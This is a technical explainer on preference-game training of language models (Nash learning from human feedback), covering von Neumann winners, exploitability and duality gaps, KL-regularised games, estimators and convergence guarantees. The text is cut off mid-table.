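# Measuring exploitability and the duality gap of language models in preference games

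## Preference games, the von Neumann winner and the gap to it

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers later adjust it towards responses that people like, usually by using comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a judge picks one, and a training algorithm makes responses like the winner more probable. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give every response a score. The language model then learns to write responses with high scores.

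A smaller family of methods leaves out the scores and treats the comparison as a game. Two models answer a prompt, and the one whose answer the judge prefers wins. Training aims for a model that no opponent beats more than half the time. Exploitability and the duality gap, two closely related quantities from game theory, measure how far a model is from that target. Both have simple definitions, but they are hard to compute because a language model has too many possible responses to list, and even more possible opponents.

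### Preferences, policies and win rates

The basic object is the preference function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, who gave this kind of training its name, read it as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. A trained preference model, or a language model with instructions to compare two answers, can take the person's place. Whoever judges, one of the two responses has to win, so

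$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1,$$

and a response ties with itself at 1/2.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. A language model is a policy once someone has fixed its sampling settings. (The same weights at a different temperature, the setting that controls how much the model randomises, make a different policy.) The win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$ is the average preference over prompts and over responses from both policies:

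$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\left[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\right].$$

### Cycles

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a score $r(x,y)$ and the preference depends only on the difference between scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Preferences of this form are transitive because numbers are ordered. If A beats B more often than not, and B beats C, then A beats C. If C beats A instead, the preferences form a cycle. No scores can describe a cycle, because they would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$.

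Psychologists have argued for decades over whether single people hold cyclic preferences, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that report cycles in human preference data. The case for taking cycles seriously doesn't depend on how that argument comes out, though, because a group can be cyclic when each of its members is perfectly consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses:

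| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

If one of the three people in the table is picked at random to judge, A beats B with probability 2/3, because persons 1 and 3 prefer A. Likewise, B beats C with probability 2/3, because persons 2 and 3 prefer B, and C beats A with probability 2/3, because persons 1 and 2 prefer C. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle arises only because they disagree with each other.

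A cycle like this one rules out a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) checked how often such an option exists among search-engine ranking functions. They sampled sets of functions from a collection of 136, simulated users' clicks to decide which ranking won each comparison, and found that the chance of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. Simulated clicks on web results differ greatly from judgements of prose, so the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are among model responses. It does suggest that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of options grows, and a language model has an enormous number of options.

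### The game and its winner

Two players choose policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The first receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the second receives $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$. The game is constant-sum because the two payoffs always add up to one, and it is symmetric because both players choose from the same policies under the same judge.

A cautious player wants the policy whose worst win rate is as high as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that it makes no difference here which player has to commit first:

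$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

By symmetry, the common value is 1/2. Every policy has a win rate of 1/2 against itself, so its worst win rate is at most 1/2, and the left side is at most 1/2. For the same reason, the best win rate against any policy is at least 1/2, so the right side is at least 1/2. Since the two sides are equal, both are 1/2, and some policy has a worst win rate of 1/2.

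Dudík and colleagues, with search engines and recommender systems in mind, gave the name "von Neumann winner" to a policy that beats or ties every other policy, but the idea is older. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "Minimax Winner" from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and gives references going back to 1965. If both players adopt a von Neumann winner, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, which is where the term "Nash learning" comes from.

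The existence proof relies on randomisation. In the three-person cycle, each fixed answer loses two times in three to some other answer, so a von Neumann winner has to randomise among answers. Where a Condorcet winner exists, always choosing it is the only von Neumann winner. Where a reward function explains the preferences, the policy that maximises the reward is a von Neumann winner, as Swamy and colleagues point out, so the game target extends reward maximisation without contradicting it. Running a model at temperature zero makes it give the same response every time, even if it has learned exactly the right mixture. This is a different policy, and it can be beaten when the preferences form a cycle.

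An option can have the highest average win rate and still not be part of the von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues give an example with five options. The fourth beats three of its four rivals and has the best chance, 54%, of beating an option drawn at random, but it loses to the first option 75% of the time. The von Neumann winner is an equal mix of the first three options, so it excludes the fourth.

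Fairness is another argument for the mixture. Munos and colleagues imagine a population of three types of people in almost equal numbers, whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores one answer slightly above the rest, and a policy that maximises reward gives only that answer. If the same type is slightly more common, the policy switches to a different answer. But the equilibrium gives each answer a probability close to one third, and these probabilities change smoothly with the population. It is less clear whether an individual user gains much from this, since each user still sees only one answer drawn from the mixture.

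The guarantee covers only the policies that the game allows. Dudík and colleagues handle prompts by treating each policy as one option in a very large table, so their winner is a probability distribution over policies. Swamy and colleagues assume that any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted, which lets them collapse that distribution into a single policy. The policies that a neural network of fixed size can represent do not necessarily satisfy this assumption. Restricting the policies can also make the von Neumann winner differ from the policy with the highest expected reward, even when the preferences contain no cycle. In another example from Munos and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly, but under a constraint on how two of the three answers may mix, the policy with the highest expected reward loses narrowly to another permitted policy, which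 wins 50 times in 99.

### Exploitability and the duality gap

A best response to $\pi$ is an opponent policy with the highest win rate against it. Exploitability is the amount by which that win rate exceeds one half:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

It is never negative, because $\pi$ can always play against itself, and it is zero only for a von Neumann winner. The duality gap is the best win rate that any opponent can achieve against $\pi$ minus the worst win rate of $\pi$ itself:

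$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In this game the gap is always twice the exploitability. Whatever one side wins the other loses, so

$$\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = 1 - \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi),$$

$$G(\pi) = 2\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - 1 = 2E(\pi).$$

The duality gap comes from a more general setting, where the two players may not be interchangeable and can have different exploitabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the gap as the sum of the two. In a preference game the players are interchangeable, so when both use the same policy, the gap is twice that policy's exploitability.

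The factor of two between exploitability and the duality gap is easy to derive but also easy to miss, because papers report one quantity or the other. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use exploitability, one half minus the worst win rate, which they also call the "exploitability gap". Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), use the duality gap, as do Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, state the factor explicitly. Ignoring a penalty term that some of these papers add, a tolerance of 0.1 lets the best opponent win 60% of comparisons if it refers to exploitability and 55% if it refers to the duality gap.

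Papers also score wins and losses on different scales. Dudík and colleagues score a certain win as +1 and a certain loss as −1, while most later papers use 1 and 0. Their $\varepsilon$-approximate von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least $1/2 - \varepsilon/2$ of the time against any opponent, so their $\varepsilon$ is twice the exploitability as defined above.

A small example shows the numbers at work. Take one prompt with three possible answers, and let

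$$P(A \succ B) = P(B \succ C) = P(C \succ A) = 0.7.$$

A policy that always answers A loses to C 70% of the time. Its exploitability is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Its own worst win rate is 0.3, so its gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Against the uniform mixture, which gives each answer a third of the time, A wins (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5, and the same sum holds for B and C. No opponent does better than a tie, and both measures are zero. Policies in between are just as quick to work out, since some single answer is always among the best responses and there are only three to try:

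| Share of A, B, C | A best response | Its win rate | Exploitability | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | always C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | always C | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | always A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | always C | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| one third each | any answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B loses most heavily to "always A", so a best response can consist entirely of answers the policy already gives. All five policies tie with the uniform mixture, so comparing them only against that mixture would not tell them apart.

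### The regularised game

Training methods for language models seldom play the bare game. They add a penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is the model that training started from. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

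which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. With a weight $\beta > 0$ on the penalty, the payoff in the regularised game is

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and a developer may want to stay near a model already known to be safe. The penalty also ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium, by making the payoff strictly curved in each player's policy. Without the penalty, the game can have many equilibria. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls the equilibrium of the penalized game a quantal response equilibrium,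 the term economists use. The penalties cancel when the two payoffs are added, so the payoffs still sum to one and the gap is still twice the exploitability.

What does not carry over is the 50% guarantee. The equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$ of the regularised game satisfies $P_\beta(\pi^*_\beta \succ \pi') \ge 1/2$ for every opponent, and moving the penalties to the other side gives

$$P(\pi^*_\beta \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

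An opponent that strays further from the reference policy may win more. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim a win rate of one half only if the KL terms are negligible. Chen and colleagues cite the resulting bias in the original game's gap as a reason to avoid regularisation.

The three-answer cycle shows the size of the effect. Suppose the reference policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, with $\beta = 0.1$. The regularised equilibrium is then roughly 58% A, 8% B and 34% C. Its regularised gap is zero by definition, but in the unregularised game an opponent that always answers C beats it about 60% of the time, which gives an exploitability of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 brings the exploitability below 0.01. Zhou and colleagues define the gap separately for each game, which is safer because a small gap is hard to interpret without knowing which game it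 refers to.

### The last policy and the average policy

A training run produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$. A claim about the run's result may concern either the last policy or the average, which is the mixture that picks one of the $T$ policies at random and answers with it.

When preferences form a cycle, the latest policy and the average policy can differ in exploitability. Take a crude training rule that replaces each policy with a best response to the one before. Starting from "always A", it moves to "always C", then to "always B", then back to "always A". Every policy has exploitability 0.2, so more training never lowers it. The average over any whole number of cycles is the uniform mixture, which has exploitability zero.

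Practical algorithms take smaller steps, but that alone doesn't solve the problem. Munos and colleagues note that the usual regret-minimising methods, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, may keep oscillating around the equilibrium while their average policy converges to it. Swamy and colleagues prove their main result for the average policy. Zhang and colleagues prove one theorem for the average policy and another for the last policy.

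Developers normally release the last policy. Releasing the average policy would mean storing every past model and running one drawn at random, which Zhou and colleagues regard as prohibitive for large models. Averaging the weights of past models takes far fewer resources, but it yields a different policy from the mixture. Munos and colleagues use weight averaging in Nash-EMA, which they describe as a first-order approximation to a mixture of past policies. A bound on the exploitability of the average policy therefore does not apply to the model that users get.

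### Why anyone wants the number

Advocates of this kind of training appeal to the equilibrium's guaranteed win rate of at least 50% against any other policy. Zhou and colleagues state this guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues give it as their reason for seeking the equilibrium. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the aim as minimising a duality gap against adaptive opponents, whereas ordinary RLHF maximises a reward.

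The guarantee covers every permitted opponent, including those nobody has built. A win rate against a chosen rival tests it for that rival alone. In the three-answer game, "always A" beats B 70% of the time and ties with the uniform mixture, so a developer who tried only those two opponents would not discover that it loses to C. Exploitability and the gap take the maximum over all opponents, so they test the guarantee directly. The guarantee holds when the gap is zero; otherwise, some opponent's win rate exceeds one half by half the gap.

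## Formulas for the best response and the gap

Take one policy $\pi$ and one prompt $x$. Every possible response $y$ has a win rate against the policy,

$$w_\pi(y \mid x) = P(y \succ \pi \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\right].$$

An opponent who knew all these numbers could write down its best response exactly, in both the original game and the regularised one.

### One response per prompt

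In the original game, an opponent that mixes several responses to a prompt wins at the average of their win rates. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the opponent loses nothing by always giving a response with the highest win rate. This gives

$$E(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y w_\pi(y \mid x)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the duality gap is twice that. A von Neumann winner may have to randomise, but its attacker never does.

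The maximum is hard to compute because it is taken over all texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text), there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens. One response is enough for a lower bound, because if it wins 70% of comparisons on some prompt, the exploitability on that prompt is at least 0.2. An upper bound must hold for every text, so even a long search that finds no stronger response doesn't prove it.

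### An opponent that has to be one network

The maximum in the formula sits inside the average over prompts, so the opponent chooses afresh for each prompt. A trained opponent has one set of weights for all of them. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that its network can represent, then

$$\max_{\pi' \in \Pi} P(\pi' \succ \pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y w_\pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

The difference can be large. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and a policy that always gives medium-length answers. On the first prompt, the judge prefers a short answer to a medium one 70% of the time, and a medium one to a long one 70% of the time. On the second prompt, these preferences are reversed. An opponent that can choose a length for each prompt gives a short answer to the first and a long answer to the second. It wins 70% of the time, so the policy's exploitability is 0.2. An opponent that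 must use the same length for both prompts wins (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 50% of the time with either short or long answers, so the policy's exploitability against such opponents is zero.

Real networks can tell prompts apart, so they lose less than this. But they have to learn which answer wins on each prompt from a limited number of examples, so a weakness specific to one prompt is hard to learn. The restricted figure can be negative if $\pi$ lies outside $\Pi$, for instance when every opponent is a much smaller model.

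Papers differ in which policies they allow the opponent to use. Tiapkin and colleagues allow every function from prompts to distributions over responses, and one of their proofs relies on this to move the optimisation inside the average over prompts. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* defines the gap over a policy class $\Pi$, which its theory assumes is finite and contains both the reference policy and the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues allow all policies that give positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy. This class excludes the exact best response in the original game, which puts all its probability on one text, but it contains policies arbitrarily close to that response.

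The guarantee of a von Neumann winner covers unrestricted opponents, so testing it requires the unrestricted figure. A developer who only wants to know whether a rival could release a single model that beats theirs needs the restricted figure, which varies with the size and design of the rival's network. Training an opponent may not find even the restricted maximum because, as Tiapkin and colleagues point out, the payoff is not convex in the network's weights, and gradient steps can stop before reaching the best weights.

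### The best response under a KL penalty

In the regularised game, an opponent $q$ facing $\pi$ on one prompt maximises its win rate minus its own penalty,

$$\sum_y q(y)\,w_\pi(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

(The penalty on $\pi$ also enters the payoff, but $q$ can't change it.) Define

$$Z_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{w_\pi(y \mid x)/\beta}\right], \qquad \nu_\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{w_\pi(y \mid x)/\beta}}{Z_\pi(x)}.$$

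$Z_\pi$ is the partition function, the constant that makes the probabilities $\nu_\pi$ add up to one. Solving the second definition for the win rate gives $w_\pi = \beta \log(\nu_\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_\pi$, with natural logarithms throughout. Substituting this into the opponent's objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z_\pi - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \nu_\pi).$$

This is largest when the KL term is zero, so the best response is $\nu_\pi$, which gives the opponent a value of $\beta \log Z_\pi$.

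Zhou and colleagues express the same best response in terms of log-probabilities, adding $w_\pi(y)/\beta$ to the reference policy's log-probability for each response and then renormalising. The optimum of ordinary RLHF has the same form, with a reward in place of the win rate. Finding a best response to a fixed policy is therefore an ordinary RLHF problem, and cycles cause no difficulty because the opposing policy does not change.

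This opponent spreads its probability across responses. If one response's win rate is ten percentage points higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

Write $E_\beta(\pi)$ for the regularised exploitability, the best opponent's regularised payoff minus one half. Restoring the penalty on $\pi$ and averaging over prompts gives

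$$E_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z_\pi(x)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

There is a second form. Let $\pi$ play against itself by setting $q = \pi$. Its win rate is one half, so $\tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\pi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\pi)$, and rearranging gives

$$E_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\pi).$$

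The regularised exploitability is $\beta$ times the divergence of the policy from its own best response, and the regularised duality gap is twice that. Both are zero only when the policy is its own best response. Every Nash-style training method that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* discusses aims at this fixed point.

Tiapkin and colleagues reach the same place by another route. They define the cost of using $\pi$ against $\mu$ as $P(\mu \succ \pi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and prove that the regularised exploitability of $\pi$ is its cost against itself minus the lowest cost that any policy can achieve against it. The first cost is $\tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The second is $1 - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\pi]$, and subtracting gives the formula above. One detail of their paper looks inconsistent at first: a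 lemma in the appendix has the exploitability as greater than or equal to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\pi)$, while a proof sketch in the main text uses an equality. Both are correct. The lemma relies on a general condition for a minimum, which also covers minima at the edge of the set of distributions, where some response has probability zero. The best response here gives every response some probability, so it never lies at the edge and the equality holds. (It does need a free opponent. With a restricted one, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\pi)$ is only an upper limit.)

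Both ways of calculating the regularised exploitability give the same result for the three-answer cycle. Suppose $\pi$ is the 80–10–10 reference policy from the earlier example, again with $\beta = 0.1$. The win rates of A, B and C against it are 0.50, 0.36 and 0.64. Then $Z_\pi$ is about 182.6, $\beta \log Z_\pi$ is 0.521, the KL term is zero, and the regularised exploitability is 0.021. The second calculation uses the best response, which is 65% A, 2% B and 33% C. The policy's divergence from it is 0.207, and multiplying this by $\beta$ also gives 0.021.

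### An estimator and its two biases

Since $Z_\pi$ is an average over the reference policy, anyone who can sample from that policy can estimate it without training an opponent. For each prompt:

1. Draw $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the reference policy.
2. Have the judge compare each of them with $m$ responses from $\pi$, and let $\hat w_i$ be the share that $y_i$ wins.
3. Compute $\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\hat w_i/\beta}\right)$.
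4. Add $\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over samples from $\pi$, and subtract one half.

The average over prompts estimates $E_\beta(\pi)$. The last step is easy because language models give exact probabilities for any text. The exponential is the difficult part, because win rates run from 0 to 1 and the terms in the sum can therefore differ by a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. At $\beta = 0.01$ it is $e^{100}$, about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, and one response can outweigh all the others combined. The result of step 3 always lies between the highest $\hat w_i$ and that number minus $\beta \log n$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a thousand samples, these bounds are 0.07 apart, so the estimator is almost the same as best-of-N search, which takes the best of $N$ samples.

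The estimate is too low when the sample misses responses that beat the policy. Suppose the policy under test is the reference policy, and that one response in a million beats it every time while all the others tie with it. At $\beta = 0.01$ the regularised exploitability is 0.36, but an evaluator who draws a thousand responses misses the winning one in 999 runs out of a thousand and reports zero. At $\beta = 0.1$ the true value is about 0.00001, so missing that response hardly matters. A larger $\beta$ makes estimation easier mainly because it makes the regularised exploitability less sensitive to rare responses.

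Noise in the win rates biases the estimate in the opposite direction, upward, because an overestimate raises the exponential by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If $\hat w_i$ has standard error $s$, the result rises by roughly $s^2/(2\beta)$. Suppose every response ties with the policy, so the true exploitability is zero, and the judge gives 25 win-or-lose verdicts per response. The standard error is then 0.1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the evaluator reports an exploitability of about 0.05. At $\beta = 0.01$ the approximation is no longer accurate, because win rates can't exceed one, but a thousand sampled responses still give an estimate of about 0.25 when the true value is zero.

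Nothing makes the two errors cancel. The first depends on $n$ and on what the reference policy tends to write, the second on $m$ and on how consistent the judge is. An evaluator can remove the second by splitting the comparisons. The first half fixes weights $p_i$ proportional to $e^{\hat w_i/\beta}$, the second half gives fresh win rates $\tilde w_i$, and step 3 becomes

$$\sum_i p_i \tilde w_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \log(n p_i).$$

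The weights describe an opponent that can be run in practice by drawing $n$ responses from the reference policy and picking the $i$-th with probability $p_i$. On average, the second sum is at least as large as this opponent's divergence from the reference policy, so the new estimate is on average no higher than the true $\beta \log Z_\pi$ and only the downward bias remains.

Training methods mostly avoid computing $Z_\pi$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) train on pairs of responses, and the partition function cancels when one response's log-probability is subtracted from the other's. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) keeps a similar constant, the mean of $e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$ under the current policy $\pi_t$, and either estimates it from a finite sample or replaces it with a fixed number. With $\eta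 = 1/\beta$, the regularised exploitability in a game whose reference policy is $\pi_t$ itself equals $1/\eta$ times the logarithm of this constant, minus one half. A fixed number may be good enough for an update step, but it would be useless for measurement because every policy would get the same score.

A cheaper check needs only samples from the policy under test. Let

$$d(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{w_\pi(y)}{\beta}.$$

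At the regularised equilibrium, $d$ is the same for every response. For a policy close to it, $E_\beta(\pi)$ is approximately $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}_\pi(d)]$. Zhou and colleagues train on the squared difference in $d$ between two responses. If both responses come from $\pi$, the average loss is twice the variance, so $\tfrac{\beta}{4}$ times the average loss approximates the regularised exploitability. Training on single random verdicts instead of win rates adds noise to the loss even at the equilibrium, so the raw training curve can't be used for this estimate.

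A more serious limitation is that the variance covers only sampled responses. In theory, Zhou and colleagues draw their pairs uniformly from all responses. Most of these would be meaningless text, so in practice they sample from the current policy at temperature 2, restricted to the ten most likely next tokens. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* shows that INPO, when learning from its own samples, may need a number of samples exponential in $1/\beta$ before its gap falls.

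### From the regularised game back to the original

Suppose a training run has brought the regularised gap all the way to zero. How badly could the policy still lose in the original game? Let an opponent always give the response $y$ to a prompt. Its KL divergence from the reference policy on that prompt is $\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. No opponent's regularised payoff exceeds one half plus the regularised exploitability, so on each prompt

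$$w_\pi(y \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; E_\beta(\pi) + \beta \log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $E_\beta(\pi) = 0$, the only general limit on what an opponent gains from $y$ is $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$.

This bound is usually too loose to be informative for text. If the reference policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 37%, the response's log-probability is about −200, and the bound at $\beta = 0.01$ is 2. The quantity being bounded cannot exceed 0.5, so the bound is informative only for responses with a log-probability above $-0.5/\beta$, which is −50 at $\beta = 0.01$ and −5 at $\beta = 0.1$. For the bound to limit the opponent's win rate with the 200-token response to 55%, $\beta$ would have to be 0.00025 or less.

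A loose bound doesn't by itself prove that anything is wrong, but the bad case does occur. Suppose a prompt has two answers, the second always beats the first, and the reference policy gives the second a probability of $e^{-200}$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the best response raises the odds of the second answer by a factor of $e^{50}$, so the regularised equilibrium gives it a probability of about $e^{-150}$. The equilibrium policy has a regularised gap of exactly zero, but in practice it never produces the better answer and loses every comparison to an opponent that does. Its exploitability in the original game is about 0.5, the worst possible value. More training doesn't help, because the policy is already at the regularised equilibrium that training aims for.

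A small regularised gap limits wins by a kind of response more tightly than wins by an exact wording. Suppose one answer in a thousand from the reference policy includes a worked example. Each such answer may have a log-probability of −200, but an opponent that samples from the reference policy until it gets one has a divergence of only $\log 1000$, or 6.9. At $\beta = 0.01$ and a regularised gap of zero, this opponent wins at most 57% of the time. A small regularised gap therefore rules out easy wins by a style that the reference policy uses occasionally. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

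For a whole rival model, the allowance is $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the reference policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an average KL divergence of 456.4 between Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, two of Google's open models. If one were the rival and the other the reference policy, the allowance would be 4.6 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.46 at $\beta = 0.001$. Even the smaller allowance is enough for a win rate of 96%. Like Zhang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues make the 50% guarantee conditional on a negligible penalty, which would require a $\beta$ far below 0.001 with divergences this large.

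Zhou and colleagues prove a theorem that shows how small $\beta$ must be to reach a duality gap of $\varepsilon$ in the original game. It assumes a uniform reference policy over $|\mathcal{Y}|$ responses and sets $\beta = \varepsilon/(4 \log |\mathcal{Y}|)$. Under that policy, $\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $\log |\mathcal{Y}|$ for every response, so this is the bound above with room left for incomplete training. For the $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.00002. The same paper describes 0.01 as the closest to the original game among the values in its simulations, which is true of those small games but doesn't carry over to text.

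One defense of the penalty is that it deliberately ignores rare responses, because the preference model may be wrong about them. Ye and colleagues treat the weight of the penalty as a measure of how far to trust that model. On this view, a win by a text that the reference policy would never write is better evidence of a flaw in the preference model than of a weakness in the policy. The argument is good for strange texts but weaker for ordinary long answers, since any particular long answer is improbable and the penalty depends only on probability.

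The regularised figure can also err in the other direction. It charges the policy under test for its own distance from the reference policy, and that charge has nothing to do with losing. Without it, what remains is a lower bound on the original exploitability, because the penalty can only reduce what an opponent gains:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z_\pi(x)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; E(\pi).$$

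With it, a policy that nobody can beat may look worse than one that loses. In the three-answer cycle, with the same 80–10–10 reference policy, the figures are:

| Share of A, B, C | Original exploitability | Regularised, β = 0.1 | Regularised, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.20 | 0.066 | 0.179 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% (reference policy) | 0.14 | 0.021 | 0.117 |
| 58%, 8%, 34% (equilibrium at β = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
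| one third each (von Neumann winner) | 0 | 0.051 | 0.005 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the untrained reference policy scores better than the von Neumann winner. At $\beta = 0.01$, the von Neumann winner correctly scores better, but only because these three answers all have a probability of at least 10% under the reference policy. Reporting the partition-function term and the KL term separately avoids this confusion, since the partition-function term is a lower bound on the original exploitability at any $\beta$.

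## What convergence and coverage theorems say about text

Nobody can search $10^{470}$ texts for the best response, but a proof could make the search unnecessary. If an algorithm provably reaches a small gap after a certain number of updates, a developer who runs that many updates knows the gap is small without measuring it. This works only if the training run meets the theorem's conditions and the theorem's constants aren't too large when the responses are texts. Papers in this field usually state their rates in notation that omits the constants.

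### The guarantees

Most of the algorithms build on one update, called mirror descent. The current policy $\pi_t$ plays against itself, and responses with high win rates gain probability:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, w_{\pi_t}(y)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The average policy then approaches a von Neumann winner, while the last policy may circle around it. Swamy and colleagues' SPO works this way, and so does SPPO, the method of *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, and INPO add a pull towards the reference policy. The last policy then settles, but at the equilibrium of the regularised game.

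*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) return to the original game by solving a series of regularised games, using each solution as the reference policy for the next. Two other methods are designed to anticipate the opponent. ONPO (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*) uses the last round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. EGPO (Zhou and colleagues) takes a trial step and then updates against the policy that step produced.

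In the table, $T$ is the number of updates, $g$ is a target for the duality gap, and "distance" means KL divergence from the equilibrium.

| Method | Policy | Game | Rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | average | original | gap falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ | exact win rates |
| Nash-MD | last | regularised | distance falls as $1/T$ | exact samples from a blend of the current and reference policies |
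| INPO | last | regularised | distance falls as $1/T$ | every policy's log-ratio to the reference policy stays within a fixed bound |
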